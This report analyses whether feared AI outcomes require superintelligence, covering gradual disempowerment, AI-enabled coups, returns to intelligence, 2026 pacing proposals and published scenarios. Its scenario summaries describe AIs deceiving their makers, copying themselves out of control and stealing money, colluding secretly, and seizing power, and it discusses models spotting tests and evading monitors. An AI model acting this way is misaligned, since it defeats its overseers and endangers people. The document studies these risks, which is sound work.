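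To displace human control this way, AI mainly has to be cheap and good enough that competition forces firms and governments to adopt it, because those that insist on human workers fall behind. AI systems don't need to have shared goals or to think better than people. Their speed and scale also matter, since people can't supervise millions of decisions a minute even if each is simple.

However, AI would have to replace people almost completely. If a tenth of essential work still needed people, those workers could stop the economy by going on strike. The tasks that hold back growth in the economists' models would therefore also protect the influence of people, at least those who could do them.

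Parts of the argument assume more than human ability. Kulveit and colleagues describe manipulation that can reliably override human judgement, laws too complex for anyone to understand, and governments that can foresee and prevent every serious protest. Human propagandists and secret police have never managed anything so thorough. Quantity might partly make up for a lack of superhuman ability, because a government with enough AI could assign an agent to every citizen. But a human-level agent would misjudge people about as often as a human does. If these stronger claims don't hold, people might lose much of their influence and still be able to recover it.

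### Whether people would let it happen

Governments have reasons to serve people besides depending on their labour. Pensioners no longer work, yet elected governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. These examples suggest that voting rights can outlast the conditions that helped produce them. They are only partly reassuring, because pensioners have working relatives who expect to retire, and Norway's government still relies on Norwegian workers and officials.

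Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would not stand by while this happened. In his view, the gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, leaving out movements, strikes, bans and other ways people push back.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, widespread fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval before AI could take control. He calls this a social singularity.

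Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might resist, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that attempts to protect people in one area may make them more vulnerable in another. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

The outcome may depend on timing. A backlash would be most effective while economies still needed human workers and armies needed human soldiers, but living standards might be rising then, and few people might see a reason to object. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that human control would decline smoothly and without opposition. But people would not always win conflicts over AI, and a society that fought over it for decades would hardly resemble the present one.

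### Obedient AI in place of soldiers and officials

The danger may be more immediate if someone sets out to exploit the fact that AI obeys. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson begins with how coups work without AI. The basic argument has four steps:

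1. Nobody can seize or keep power by force without the cooperation of many people, and those people can refuse.
2. AI and the machines it operates could do enough of their work to make their cooperation unnecessary.
3. The AI would obey the group even when its orders were illegal.
4. The group could gain control of the AI before anyone else was able to stop it.

Therefore a small group could seize power against the wishes of almost everyone.

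A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an illegal order has to pass through 1,000 soldiers and officials, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody does so is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people had to agree, the chance would be 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do and may fear punishment. History has plenty of armies that obeyed terrible orders. Still, Amodei makes the same point about autocracies, which need people to carry out their orders and are limited by what those people are willing to do.

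This argument requires AI that is reliable and obedient, and a group that has access to it. Unlike Karnofsky's argument, it does not require hundreds of millions of copies or an AI with aims of its own. Software could replace many officials, analysts and censors, but replacing soldiers and police would also take large numbers of drones or robots, which someone would have to build and maintain.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with AI more capable than human experts, which could make a coup easier by giving a small group better strategy and weapons than its opponents. But their central idea doesn't depend on AI being smarter than people. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and an AI soldier wouldn't have to be more intelligent than they are to obey every time.

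Existing safeguards have the best chance of working at the access step. Courts, legislatures, rival commanders and the press would have reason to object if one office gained sole control of an AI workforce. But democracies designed many of their protections assuming that misusing an army or an intelligence service would take many willing people. Amodei therefore suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need a direct role in overseeing fully autonomous weapons. He also names AI companies as a possible threat, though they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state.

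Competition between countries would offer limited protection. If several powers had equally capable AI, they might be unable to conquer one another, but Amodei points out that each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself. Nuclear deterrence would not protect these populations either, because it works between states.

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But laws are often unclear in a crisis, and an AI that can refuse a president's orders might also do so for bad reasons. Making AI perfectly obedient reduces the risk of an AI revolt but increases the risk of a coup. Requiring several independent people to approve important orders avoids part of this dilemma, as long as a group trying to seize power cannot remove the requirement.

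A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A leader who had replaced the army with machines, for example, would have no soldiers to call on if the machines stopped obeying. An attempted coup would therefore also make it easier for AI with aims of its own to take control.

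## Outcomes in which large gains come slowly or are refused

An economy of copied workers, a gradual loss of human influence and an AI-assisted coup could all happen without any mind more intelligent than humans can be. Even if developers could build such minds, the world might still look familiar for years because the minds had to wait for slow experiments, firms took decades to make use of them, or people chose not to build them.

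### How much a smarter mind helps

The returns to intelligence on a task are how much sooner people would reach the goal if smarter minds worked on it. Dario Amodei proposed this idea, adapted from the economics of labour and capital, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. He asks what would run out if intelligence were plentiful.

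*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five answers. Experiments take time. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict well. People may refuse to cooperate, or a decision may need their approval. Physical laws set limits that thinking can't change.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug to prevent deaths from heart disease takes twelve years to develop. Researchers spend six years choosing a target, designing a molecule and planning a trial. They then spend a year recruiting patients and five years following them. If smarter minds do the thinking s times faster, the total is

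years = 6 / s + 6

A theorem that takes a mathematician twelve years of pure thought has no second term.

| Time spent thinking | Drug | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 years | 12 years |
| A tenth | 6.6 years | 1.2 years |
| A hundredth | 6.1 years | 6 weeks |
| None | 6 years | No time |

Even a brilliant designer could at most halve the time needed to develop the drug. This is one reason to expect AI to transform mathematics before medicine.

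The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that the drug fails. Suppose only one candidate in ten works. A company testing them one at a time would need ten trials on average, or fifty years of following patients. If a better designer's candidates worked half the time, it would need two trials on average, or ten years. A company that could afford to test ten at once would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success after five years with the ordinary designer, and 99.9 per cent with the better one.

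A more effective drug is also easier to test. If h is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, a standard trial with two equal groups has to continue until roughly

deaths = 31 / (ln h)²

A trial needs about 630 deaths to show that a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, and about 65 to show that a drug halves it. But researchers cannot learn in the first year of a trial whether the protection lasts five years, or whether the drug damages the liver in the fourth year. With an accurate simulation of the body, they might answer such questions sooner, though building one would probably require records of people who had taken similar drugs for years.

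In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That is only enough time for one or two five-year trials in a row, so the forecast seems to require that most new treatments work the first time or that regulators accept shorter trials.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still expects too little from smarter AI, and doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Amodei partly agrees. He expects intelligence to make it possible to get around more of the other constraints over time, though never all of them. For example, better drug candidates would reduce the number of trials needed, though they wouldn't make any trial shorter.

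Amodei also wrote in 2024 that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit what smarter systems could do. If he is right, AI could quickly become much more intelligent but still change medicine or manufacturing slowly.

The returns will not be low everywhere, though. Breaking into a computer network does not require patients, factories or a five-year wait, so a much smarter AI might become a dangerous attacker long before it cured a disease.

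### Invention, application and adoption

Even a finished cure takes time to reach patients. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) centre their account of AI on such delays. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They intend the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

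*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. Training a new language model is invention, building a research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In slides with the same title as the paper, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, as when individuals use AI to make simple apps, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. He also stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

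Faster progress in AI directly shortens only the first stage. If a hospital needs ten years to change its records, training and liability rules, getting a model a year earlier saves it little time. In a later guide to their argument, summarised in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots almost at once. They say that people can get access to a tool instantly, but that integrating it meaningfully into work still takes time.

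Radiology is a common example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The case shows that good tools don't necessarily replace the people who use them, but most of the clinic's models do one narrow job. A radiologist also consults with colleagues, plans procedures and takes responsibility for mistakes, and a human-level AI could do at least the first two.

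The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would fit into a firm with little change to the firm, whereas factories had to rebuild their production lines around electric motors. The AI might also help the firm reorganise. Adoption would then depend more on trust, law and cost than on the firm's ability to redesign its work, and it could be much faster than electrification. But present systems still learn poorly on the job, so this reply applies to AI that nobody has yet deployed.

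### The sceptics' view of superintelligence after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with people who expect superintelligence. They reject a single scale of intelligence and advise against the word "superintelligence" because they consider it incoherent, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"*. They expect many people to find work monitoring AI. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and say this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

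Some critics think the label "normal technology" hides how much its proponents concede. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post objects that a system capable of this would think much as people do, and that it is strange to call it normal technology. A world in which AI made most major business decisions would be very different from today's, even if it came about slowly, although Narayanan could reply that executives already defer to consultants and software.

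The events of 2026 weaken some parts of their view more than others. AI's mathematical results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot far surpass people at important intellectual work, but they are little evidence of how soon hospitals or law firms will change. The claim about control looks weaker, because OpenAI now says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have held back training to work on safety and security.

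Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. After a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, Wang wrote that models are now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field. He wrote that they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Plumbing means the infrastructure that connects a model to the data and tools it needs. He adds that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

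Wang and the sceptics name many of the same obstacles but disagree about how long they will last. His software examples support his view, since two years of work on context and practical skill turned models that could pass mathematics competitions into capable programmers. The drug example suggests that the obstacles will last longer in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as medicine.

His inference from mathematics to AI research is weaker. OpenAI's agents still failed at most jobs that involved writing code to run models for users, even though those jobs were hardly more intellectually demanding than the open mathematical problems its models were solving. Whether the agents' lack of know-how counts as a lack of intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. By that definition, a model that cannot learn in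 months what a new employee learns in weeks has a gap in its intelligence.

Slow adoption can still lead to large changes. Electricity took decades to spread, but the world it produced would have astonished someone from 1880. If AI is normal in that sense, no single year will look revolutionary, but the second premise of the argument being tested still fails over a long enough period.

### People who decline to build it

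Wang also criticises the industry's assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely, which he calls lazy thinking. Refusing to build it is one of Chalmers's defeaters, which are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters arise when those who could build the systems do not want to, or when someone else prevents them.

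A motivational defeater has to cover nearly everyone with the ability, since one determined exception could be enough, so competition matters a great deal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in one country or worldwide.

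In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

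On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more specific form of restraint. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they published it within hours of a second essay by Amodei. The two principles in their statement for OpenAI are that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold.

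They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursued the goals people intended, might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, so enhancing people would, in principle, also allow more capable machines.

The proposal would allow superintelligence up to a limit, so it rules out unlimited gains but not large ones. Altman and Brockman go further only as a last resort. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

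They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss described earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7.

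Jakub Pachocki had already proposed, in OpenAI's post on perplexity, that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date.

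### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it a poor basis for a limit. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

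| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which leaves the loss almost unchanged. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, at nearly the same loss.

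Loss is also easy to manipulate. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, says that Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it. Mowshowitz notes that a developer's score depends on the test text and on how its software divides that text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

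Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that led companies to train smaller models more aggressively might therefore make those models less safe. But Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could account for some of the improvement.

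In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out another problem with Kaplan's reply. Companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, and capability might then jump when the limit rose.

These objections rule out a limit based on loss alone. They are weaker against OpenAI's proposal, since both Pachocki and the November statement would combine perplexity with other measurements, and Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. But a combined standard would have to specify what happens when the measurements disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

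A more basic problem is that Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and perplexity does not compare it with people. Someone would have to work out which perplexity score corresponds to being, say, moderately smarter than the best human. In the past, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the conversion would be a guess.

Kaplan would replace a single limit with a capability score measured after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. These checks would be harder to game than a single limit, but also harder for rival companies and governments to agree on.

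### Six weeks and fourteen days

These proposals were still under discussion when Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

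Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. For the whole industry, Amodei favours a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The figures are medians of wide distributions:

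| Measure | Delay to AI that matches the best AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities in general by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so a run that starts later can use better methods. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

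Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may hurt a company in a close race and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's work during the delay, which could make its next model safer. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, is transferring more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

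Another advantage of a waiting period is that it would limit how short the time between model generations could become during an intelligence explosion. If every new model had to wait 75 days before helping to build the next, no more than about five generations could fit into a year, though progress could still be fast. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

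Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company decides what counts as safety research. The author still believes Anthropic moved the date, because it had told investors of a delay of more than a month in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei also wants the law to require independent evaluators with employee-like access, which would reduce the need for trust.

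### How long restraint could last

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the slowdown will never begin if the US always wants a larger lead.

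ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not learn from American models and methods. Some forms of slowdown would therefore shrink the American lead less than many people assume. For example, if American companies held back finished models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

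Lifland thinks even a year would be far too short, because making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. An agreement looked unlikely after the reactions in September, although Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Without an agreement, the restraint being offered in late 2026 would delay large gains in intelligence by only weeks or months.

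If governments did agree on a lasting limit, they would have to monitor chips and laboratories around the world for as long as it held. Companies would meanwhile keep using existing AI. A column in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that, with enough data centres to run them, today's systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if all work on better ones stopped. If the limit were set at or just above the human level, AI workers could still be cheap, and governments and companies might no longer need most people's labour.

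## Published scenarios sorted by whether they need superintelligence

Few published scenarios keep AI at the human level for long. Most either stop before that level or continue to superintelligence. We can judge how much a scenario depends on superintelligence by removing it and checking which events could still happen.

Applying this test means removing every mind far more intelligent than the best human. Human-level AI stays, in any number and at any speed, and it may still be superhuman at particular tasks such as programming. People's beliefs stay too, so a government can still fear superintelligence even though nobody will build it. A scenario fails the test if the events that define it could no longer happen. It survives in a weaker form if much the same result could happen more slowly, less completely or less certainly.

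### How the authors built their scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark sketched twelve outcomes, without dates or probabilities, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. The outcomes differ mainly in whether superintelligence exists, who is in charge and what becomes of people.

AI has the upper hand in half of the scenarios. A Benevolent Dictator openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. A Protector God is almost all-knowing and all-powerful, but intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. A Gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, but this holds technology back forever. A Zookeeper keeps some people alive, and they lament their fate. Conquerors get rid of humanity by a method people don't understand. Descendants replace humanity so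 gracefully that people see them as worthy heirs.

The Enslaved God is a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce wealth and technology, for good or ill. In the Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads (brain emulations). No superintelligences live in the Egalitarian Utopia, which replaces property with a guaranteed income. In the remaining three outcomes, superintelligence never arrives. A human-led surveillance state bans research that could lead to it (1984), people go back to living somewhat like the Amish (Reversion), or humanity destroys itself (Self-destruction).

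The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios more systematically. It listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 possible worlds. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and revised the resulting scenarios with advice from 20 outside experts. It chose not to assign them probabilities.

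*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that came out of this process, each with two endings, and arranges them by how fast AI advances and how few developers control it. In Plateau, developers run out of good training data and progress stalls. In Big AI, three American companies control about 85 per cent of the market for advanced AI. In Diplomacy, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. In Arms Race, the United States and China confront each other over Taiwan. In Take-off, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent.

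Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible. They have since revised their forecasts. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*. The story branches in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that may be deceiving its makers.

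In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal, and in 2030 the AI they design together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, researchers build a more transparent series of AIs that stay loyal to their makers, and an American-led world government emerges. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and do not recommend either course.

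### The scenarios sorted

| Set | Fail | Survive in weaker form | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Benevolent Dictator, Gatekeeper, Protector God | Libertarian Utopia, Enslaved God, Conquerors, Descendants, Zookeeper | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |
| Centre for Future Generations | None | Licensed Utopia (Diplomacy), The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control (Take-off) | A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem (Plateau), The Agent Economy and Silicon Blackmail (Big AI), Unstable Pause (Diplomacy), Hot War and Multipolar World (Arms Race) |
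| *AI 2027* | Slowdown ending | Race ending | None |

Without superintelligence, four of the 24 outcomes fail, nine hold in a weaker form and eleven are unaffected. These counts don't show how likely the outcomes are, because authors choose scenarios partly for variety. Several of the placements are also debatable.

### AI that governs well

The Benevolent Dictator has to be far wiser than the people it governs, because it keeps their consent by running society better than they could. A million AIs of human-level ability could work tirelessly, but they would know no better than human officials how to settle a dispute over religion or taxes. The Protector God would need even more foresight to steer the world without being noticed. The Gatekeeper requires superintelligence by definition, since it is a superintelligence that guards against rival ones.

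The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. A small committee could certainly control a workforce of obedient human-level AIs. But the peace depends on a treaty that American and Chinese superintelligences design and enforce, and China's government later falls in a bloodless coup that these AIs have planned for years. Human diplomats and spies have never managed anything comparable, so this ending belongs with the scenarios that need superintelligence.

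More of The Cognitive Revolution, a version of Take-off, could happen without superintelligence. Its double-digit growth, universal basic income and scarcity of paid work could still come from cheap copies of human-level AI workers. Hanson's model gave even faster growth. But people in this scenario let AI run whole organisations because it is nearly always right, which human-level AI would not be.

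### AI that takes control

Doing harm usually takes less ability than governing well. People have imprisoned and massacred others without being cleverer than their victims. A large enough population of human-level AIs might therefore act as Conquerors or as a Zookeeper if its members worked together, though the assumption that they would is the weakest step in Karnofsky's argument. These AIs could not use a method beyond human understanding, so people would have a better chance of foreseeing and resisting an attack. Descendants is also possible without superintelligence, though people would have less reason to step aside for heirs who were only their equals.

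In the race ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 wins officials' trust through office politics and lobbying. They note in an appendix that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and strategy as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many of the officials already believe the AI is safe and are afraid of losing to China.

Its technical work would be harder to replace. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers, but it makes progress in algorithms only about 50 times as fast because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a speed-up beyond about 25 times would require much better judgement about which experiments to run than the best human researchers have, so without that judgement, progress at this point would be at most half as fast.

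Agent-4 also has to make its successor share its goals, a problem human researchers have not solved. It has some advantages over them besides intelligence, such as being able to try designs that contain copies of itself. A human-level Agent-4 might therefore succeed eventually, but people would have longer to catch it.

More of the plot of Loss of Control depends on superintelligence. Its AIs have conflicting goals, yet they negotiate in secret for months. They then assassinate dozens of leaders within a day and need only six weeks to work out how to build a successor that faithfully serves a compromise between them. A conspiracy on that scale among human-level AIs would probably leak or break up. People could still lose control to AI that had taken over armies and infrastructure, but probably in a messier and more contested way.

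### Sharing the world with machines

Whether the Libertarian Utopia needs superintelligence is debatable, because superintelligences live in it but its order depends on property rights. Without superintelligences, humans, cyborgs and uploads could still own things and trade. People with land could live on rent from a machine economy. Their property might even be safer, since nobody would be clever enough to reliably trick them out of it. But uploads could copy themselves until they vastly outnumbered everyone else, and they could then rewrite the law in their favour without superhuman intelligence. The society would be poorer than Tegmark's version and might be no more stable.

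The Egalitarian Utopia doesn't need superintelligence, as long as human-level AI can produce enough for everyone. It may even be more stable if superintelligence can't be built, because then nobody could use it to overturn the utopia.

Without superintelligence, the Enslaved God becomes a captive workforce of human-level AIs. Whoever controlled it could still grow very rich, but its inventions would be ones that good engineers could produce in time. In Licensed Utopia, a treaty lets a few audited companies develop very advanced AI, and world growth reaches 7 per cent a year. Without superintelligence, cheap human-level AI workers might well produce that growth, but the promised breakthroughs in cancer research and superconductors would probably take longer.

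The two endings of Big AI need even less intelligence. In The Agent Economy, AI does about 40 per cent of America's cognitive work by 2029, although people still check important decisions. In Silicon Blackmail, AI companies warn that they may withdraw from Europe, and the European Union weakens its data rules. The threat works because European businesses depend on these companies, and AI that sometimes makes mistakes is enough to make them dependent. In Decentralised Mayhem, criminals' AI agents have only shallow insight, but there are enough of them to overwhelm small firms and local governments.

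### Superintelligence that people only fear

The surveillance state in the 1984 scenario needs police, informers and officials who believe that AI research is dangerous. It could exist even if superintelligence were technically impossible, because its officials might never find out. Human-level AI would make their surveillance easier.

In Arms Race, China's president also acts partly out of fear, because projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029 and that such AI might disable China's nuclear weapons. This fear leads to both Hot War and Multipolar World, though superintelligence appears in neither. If everyone knew that superintelligence was impossible, the president would have less reason to act, but he would still worry about American cyberattacks and the older dispute over Taiwan.

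Unstable Pause ends with an AI whose research intuition matches that of specialised scientists in most fields. Its developer can run tens of thousands of copies at about 50 times human speed. At 20,000 copies, that equals the work of a million scientists. Both governments hurry to profit from such systems before their moratorium comes up for review, so rivalry undermines the pause without superintelligence.

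### The argument for a decisive advantage

Many of the scenarios that fail or weaken without superintelligence involve what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The Centre for Future Generations sets the bar lower, at AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by greatly improving missile defence. It left decisive strategic advantage out of its nine main factors because it expects such an advantage to follow from superintelligence.

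Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* runs roughly as follows:

1. One project will probably reach the threshold of rapid self-improvement before its rivals.
2. If the rise from there to superintelligence takes less time than the rivals need to catch up, there will for a while be only one superintelligence.
3. That system will be far better than any human group at research, hacking, strategy, persuasion and making money.
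4. It can use these abilities to gain a decisive strategic advantage while it has no equal.
5. It, or whoever controls it, will probably use the advantage to prevent rivals from arising.

Therefore the first superintelligence may determine how the whole world is run.

The United States is the obvious counterexample to the fifth step. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom replies that human leaders hold back because of scruples, fear of failure and uncertainty about whether their plans will work. A superintelligence might have no such scruples and much less uncertainty.

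Bostrom accepts that whether one project ends up in front depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes. He thinks a rise lasting days would almost certainly leave one project in front, one lasting decades probably would not, and one lasting several months might or might not. The rise in *AI 2027* takes several months, and for much of the story the leading Chinese company is only two or three months behind OpenBrain. China would therefore begin its own rise before OpenBrain had finished.

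But a short lead can grow. In August 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms by a factor of 25 and the Chinese company's by only 10. Two months at those rates would give OpenBrain 50 months of ordinary progress and its rival 20.

Yet a ceiling on capability would let the rival catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if ordinary research would reach hard limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A company that reached those limits two months before its rival could advance no further, so its lead would matter only if it could use those two months to gain lasting power.

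That would be difficult if the power depended on things that someone has to build. American factories make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. To neutralise a rival's nuclear submarines, the leader might need a few thousand undersea drones to find and follow them. Building and testing the drones would give the rival time to negotiate, copy the designs or attack, as China does in Hot War by bombing American data centres. A short lead is more dangerous in software than in weapons because a cyberattack doesn't require a factory.

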